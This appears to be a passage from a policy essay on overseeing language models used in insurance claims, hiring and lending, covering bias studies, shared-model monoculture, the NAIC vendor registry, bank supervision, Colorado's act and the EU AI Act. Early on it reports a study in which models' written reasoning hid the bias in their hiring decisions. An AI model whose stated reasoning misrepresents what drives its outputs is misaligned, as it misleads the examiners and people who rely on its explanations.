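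That remedy looks less reliable in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so an examiner who reads a tool's explanations instead of testing its outputs could miss it.

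*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models generally scored women higher than men but scored Black men lower. An employer who compared only men with women would have missed the bias against Black men.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the findings are weak evidence of which groups today's models favor. But they show that the direction of a bias can depend on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. The insurer therefore has to test its own tool with its own prompt rather than rely on a certificate from the developer.

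A paired test mostly detects disparate treatment and can miss proxies. For example, the tool might count long gaps between doctor's visits against claimants, and Black claimants might have more gaps because fewer could afford to go. Changing the name doesn't change the gaps, so both copies get the same recommendation and the tool passes. To detect this effect, the insurer still has to compare real outcomes between groups, which again raises the problem of estimating race.

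### When many firms depend on one model

If ten insurers rely on one model, they may all refuse the same people, and no insurer could see this by testing its own tool, however carefully. In the earlier example, three firms with a shared score all rejected the same 1,000 applicants, while independent decisions would have left about 10 people rejected by all three. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect as the actual share of people rejected by every firm, divided by the share expected from independent decisions. In the example, the ratio is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100.

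In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how each builder adapted it. Two vendors that use the same language model may therefore produce rather different claims tools.

An insurance department that told insurers to spread their business among several developers might gain little variety, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. The errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

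Shared models can also hurt the firms that use them. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that two employers can make worse hires overall if both adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either employer's own judgment. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a candidate low, there is no independent assessment that might correct the mistake.

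More recent work has tempered the concern. Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity: Which Is It?* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with different prompts. The models were similar, but few people got a bad result from all of them, and changing the prompt alone produced some variety. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) found that a shared evaluation can even help applicants as a group, since more of them get their first choice. Applicants with a high shared score get every offer and can pick the best, but an applicant whose score is wrongly low gets none and does not share in the group's gain.

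Being rejected everywhere can also be the correct outcome, as when a borrower clearly cannot repay. The ratio is evidence of harm only when the refusals are wrong, and to determine that, an overseer has to know how the rejected people would have done if accepted.

Unlike someone applying for a loan or a job, a disability claimant cannot take her claim to another company. A shared model would hurt her by undervaluing the same kind of illness at every insurer. If it tended to omit findings about chronic pain, for example, customers with chronic pain would fare badly at all of them, and each insurer would see only a few dozen such customers.

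Imsirovic similarly told the regulators that each insurer sees its own dependence on a supplier, but a weakness in a supplier that many insurers share can affect all of them at once. An insurance department could look for shared suppliers by asking its insurers who developed their models, a question the NAIC's draft examination supplement includes for high-risk models. But insurers may answer with the name of the software vendor, and the department would not learn that local banks and employers use the same language model.

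### A registry for insurers' vendors

The NAIC's proposed framework for outside data and models would let insurance regulators deal with vendors directly. Officials from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025), and the NAIC opened it for comment in December 2025. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) reports that a vendor would have to register with a state's insurance department before insurers could use its product. The vendor would submit documentation on its model when it registered and attest every year that it followed governance requirements. Regulators would give its trade secrets the same confidentiality as an insurer's.

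The draft covered products used in pricing, underwriting, claims, medical utilization review, marketing and fraud detection, according to Mondaq. It would therefore have included the disability insurer's claims tool. Commenters objected to the cost and doubted that state departments had the legal authority to regulate vendors. Several wanted to limit the framework to pricing and underwriting, or to regulate insurers' use of vendors' products instead of the vendors themselves. One commenter, in a letter in the NAIC (2026) collection, preferred a structure that would identify vendors meeting certain best practices while insurers remained accountable.

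By March 2026 the regulators had partly agreed. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), they reached a consensus on a registry focused on governance, with a consistent national framework for pricing and underwriting "as the first step". They described registration as a way to improve transparency and said they did not intend a full licensing process.

Insurance departments see claims models least, and language models are particularly useful for claims because so much of the material is text. Imsirovic said insurers were using AI to help adjusters with claim summaries. Starting the registry with pricing is understandable, because departments already review rates and have clear authority over them. But if the first version leaves out claims tools, the registry will mostly help regulators with models they can already ask about in a rate filing.

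The framework may also exclude the company that trained the model. Foley & Lardner describe its target as vendors "contracted with insurers", and in the example the developer has a contract only with the software vendor. Commenters complained that terms such as "model" and "third-party vendor" were too broad, so a narrower definition could leave the developer out. A regulator could avoid deciding whether the developer is included by requiring the software vendor to name the underlying model and report when it changes. The regulator could then count how many insurers depend on each model without registering its developer.

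### Bank supervisors' guidance

US bank supervisors began overseeing models early. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on how banks should build, check and control them. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it in April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk practices should determine the controls for such systems. The guidance therefore covers an ordinary credit-scoring formula but not a language model that recommends refusing a loan.

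Some of the guidance would have suited language models well. A bank should understand a vendor's model, compare its results with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it remains reliable, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Banks should also consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. But that advice concerns the models within one bank and doesn't cover whether other banks depend on the same supplier.

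The exclusion matters less for discrimination than it might seem, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under that definition, a model that unfairly refuses good borrowers is a risk mainly because the bank could lose business or face legal costs. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues.

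*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The agencies had promised a request for information on generative and agentic AI. In June, they were questioning banks privately but were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

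Meanwhile, in September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to include agentic AI, which the federal agencies had excluded (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

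The OCC filled much of the gap in November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes, and it calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include testing, compliance and vendor risk. Examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much it can do alone and how closely people supervise it, rather than how advanced it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

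This is a better approach than sorting systems by technique. By the same reasoning, an insurance examiner would treat the disability insurer's summaries as high-stakes, because a claimant can lose her income if a summary omits a sentence. But the OCC's framework is for examiners and does not bind banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations, and its summary repeatedly describes what a bank "may" do. The agency is also revising its approach to suppliers, and OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk from September.

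Within seven months, bank supervisors excluded language models from one document and covered them in another. A legislature would have struggled to move that fast. The drawback of this faster route is that a bank can ignore both documents without directly breaking a rule.

### The claims tool under Colorado's act

Colorado's new act binds companies, but several exclusions could keep a language model outside its scope. The disability insurer is exempt when practicing insurance, so the wording of the exclusions matters here mainly for the vendor and the developer. If an employer or lender used a similar tool, the wording would also determine whether the applicant has any rights under the act.

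Suppose first that the vendor sells a version that only writes summaries. Under the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, automated decision-making technology does not include a tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The vendor would then owe the insurer no documents. But in tests, Rickman found the bias in the summaries. If a summary leaves out the strongest evidence for a claim, the adjuster can decide honestly and still be wrong.

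The attorney general could argue that the law covers the tool. The exclusion ends with the odd phrase "for human review of administrative processing", and deciding whether someone is too ill to work is hardly administrative. A separate exclusion for summaries applies only if the system makes no recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. A model that drops the specialist's finding has arguably inferred that it is unimportant. The attorney general may write rules on what counts as material influence, and an example about summaries would be useful.

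The version in the example also recommends refusing the claim, so the act covers it. The vendor must then give the insurer the documents and update notices that the act requires from developers. But the vendor has to describe the categories of training data only "to the extent known", and a vendor that rents another company's model may know very little about its training data.

The model's developer can probably avoid these duties. The maker of a component counts as a developer under the act only if it designed, marketed or configured the component for use in such a system, contracted to supply it for that use, or did something similar. The maker does not count as a developer if someone else builds the component into a decision tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells access to a general model is therefore safer if it never asks how its customers use the model. It loses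 that protection if it signs a contract to supply a model for claims decisions.

A separate exclusion covers chat systems that answer consumers' questions or generate content for them, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their acceptable-use policy forbids such use. If a landlord pasted ten rental applications into a general chatbot and asked it to rank them, contrary to its terms, the chatbot's developer would have no duty to the landlord, because the documentation duties apply only to uses for which the developer sold or configured the system. The landlord is less likely to be exempt, because the exclusion fails if "a person" intends to use the technology in a consequential decision, as the landlord did.

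This divides the blame fairly for one landlord's choice, but it works less well if thousands of landlords do the same thing. The act does not require the developer to check whether customers obey its policy, although the developer may be the only company that could see the pattern. The rejected tenants might not get much of an explanation either, because a deployer has to name the types and sources of data behind a decision only to the extent that the developer has given it the necessary information.

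A vendor's duties also depend on the type of insurance. The exemption for organizations covered by HIPAA extends to their "business associates", outside companies that handle patient data for them. A vendor that sells the claims tool to a health insurer would normally qualify, so it would not have to provide documents under the act for that work. Disability insurers are not generally subject to HIPAA as health plans, so the vendor would have to document the same tool for them.

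### Europe's duties on the developer

The EU's AI Act regulates model developers directly. Since August 2025, companies placing new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. They must also tell firms that build a model into their own systems about its capabilities and limitations. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

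For the claims tool, this information would go to the software vendor rather than the insurer, and it would be less detailed than what the regulator can get. The vendor's list includes the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated them. The documentation for regulators also covers, where applicable, the developer's methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data. If the developer withholds required information, the vendor can complain to the European Commission.

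The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines as high as those for breaching the high-risk duties. No American overseer of the disability insurer has comparable authority over the company that trained the insurer's model.

Under the Act, a firm that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as pricing health insurance, takes on the legal duties of that system's provider. Its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. A supervisor that cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the Commission to obtain it. This design is much better than Colorado's, because the firm that creates the high-risk use cannot use ignorance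 of the underlying model as an excuse.

But these supply-chain duties apply only if the use is high-risk, and the Act's list does not seem to include insurance claims. The vendor's tool would probably be high-risk if a life insurer used it to read medical records and assess applicants. If the insurer used it to refuse claims, the developer would owe the vendor only what it owes every business customer. A claimant might then be better protected by European privacy law, if a court applied the reasoning of the SCHUFA case to an adjuster who "draws strongly" on the tool's recommendation.

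The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble mentions bias and discrimination, so a model that caused unfair refusals across Europe could in principle count as a systemic risk.

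In practice, the duties focus on dangers other than discrimination. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code does not require them to compare how a model treats applicants or claimants with different names. The Commission could ask for such tests if it suspected large-scale discrimination. Until it does, a developer can meet its duties without checking whether its model summarizes a woman's back injury differently from a man's.
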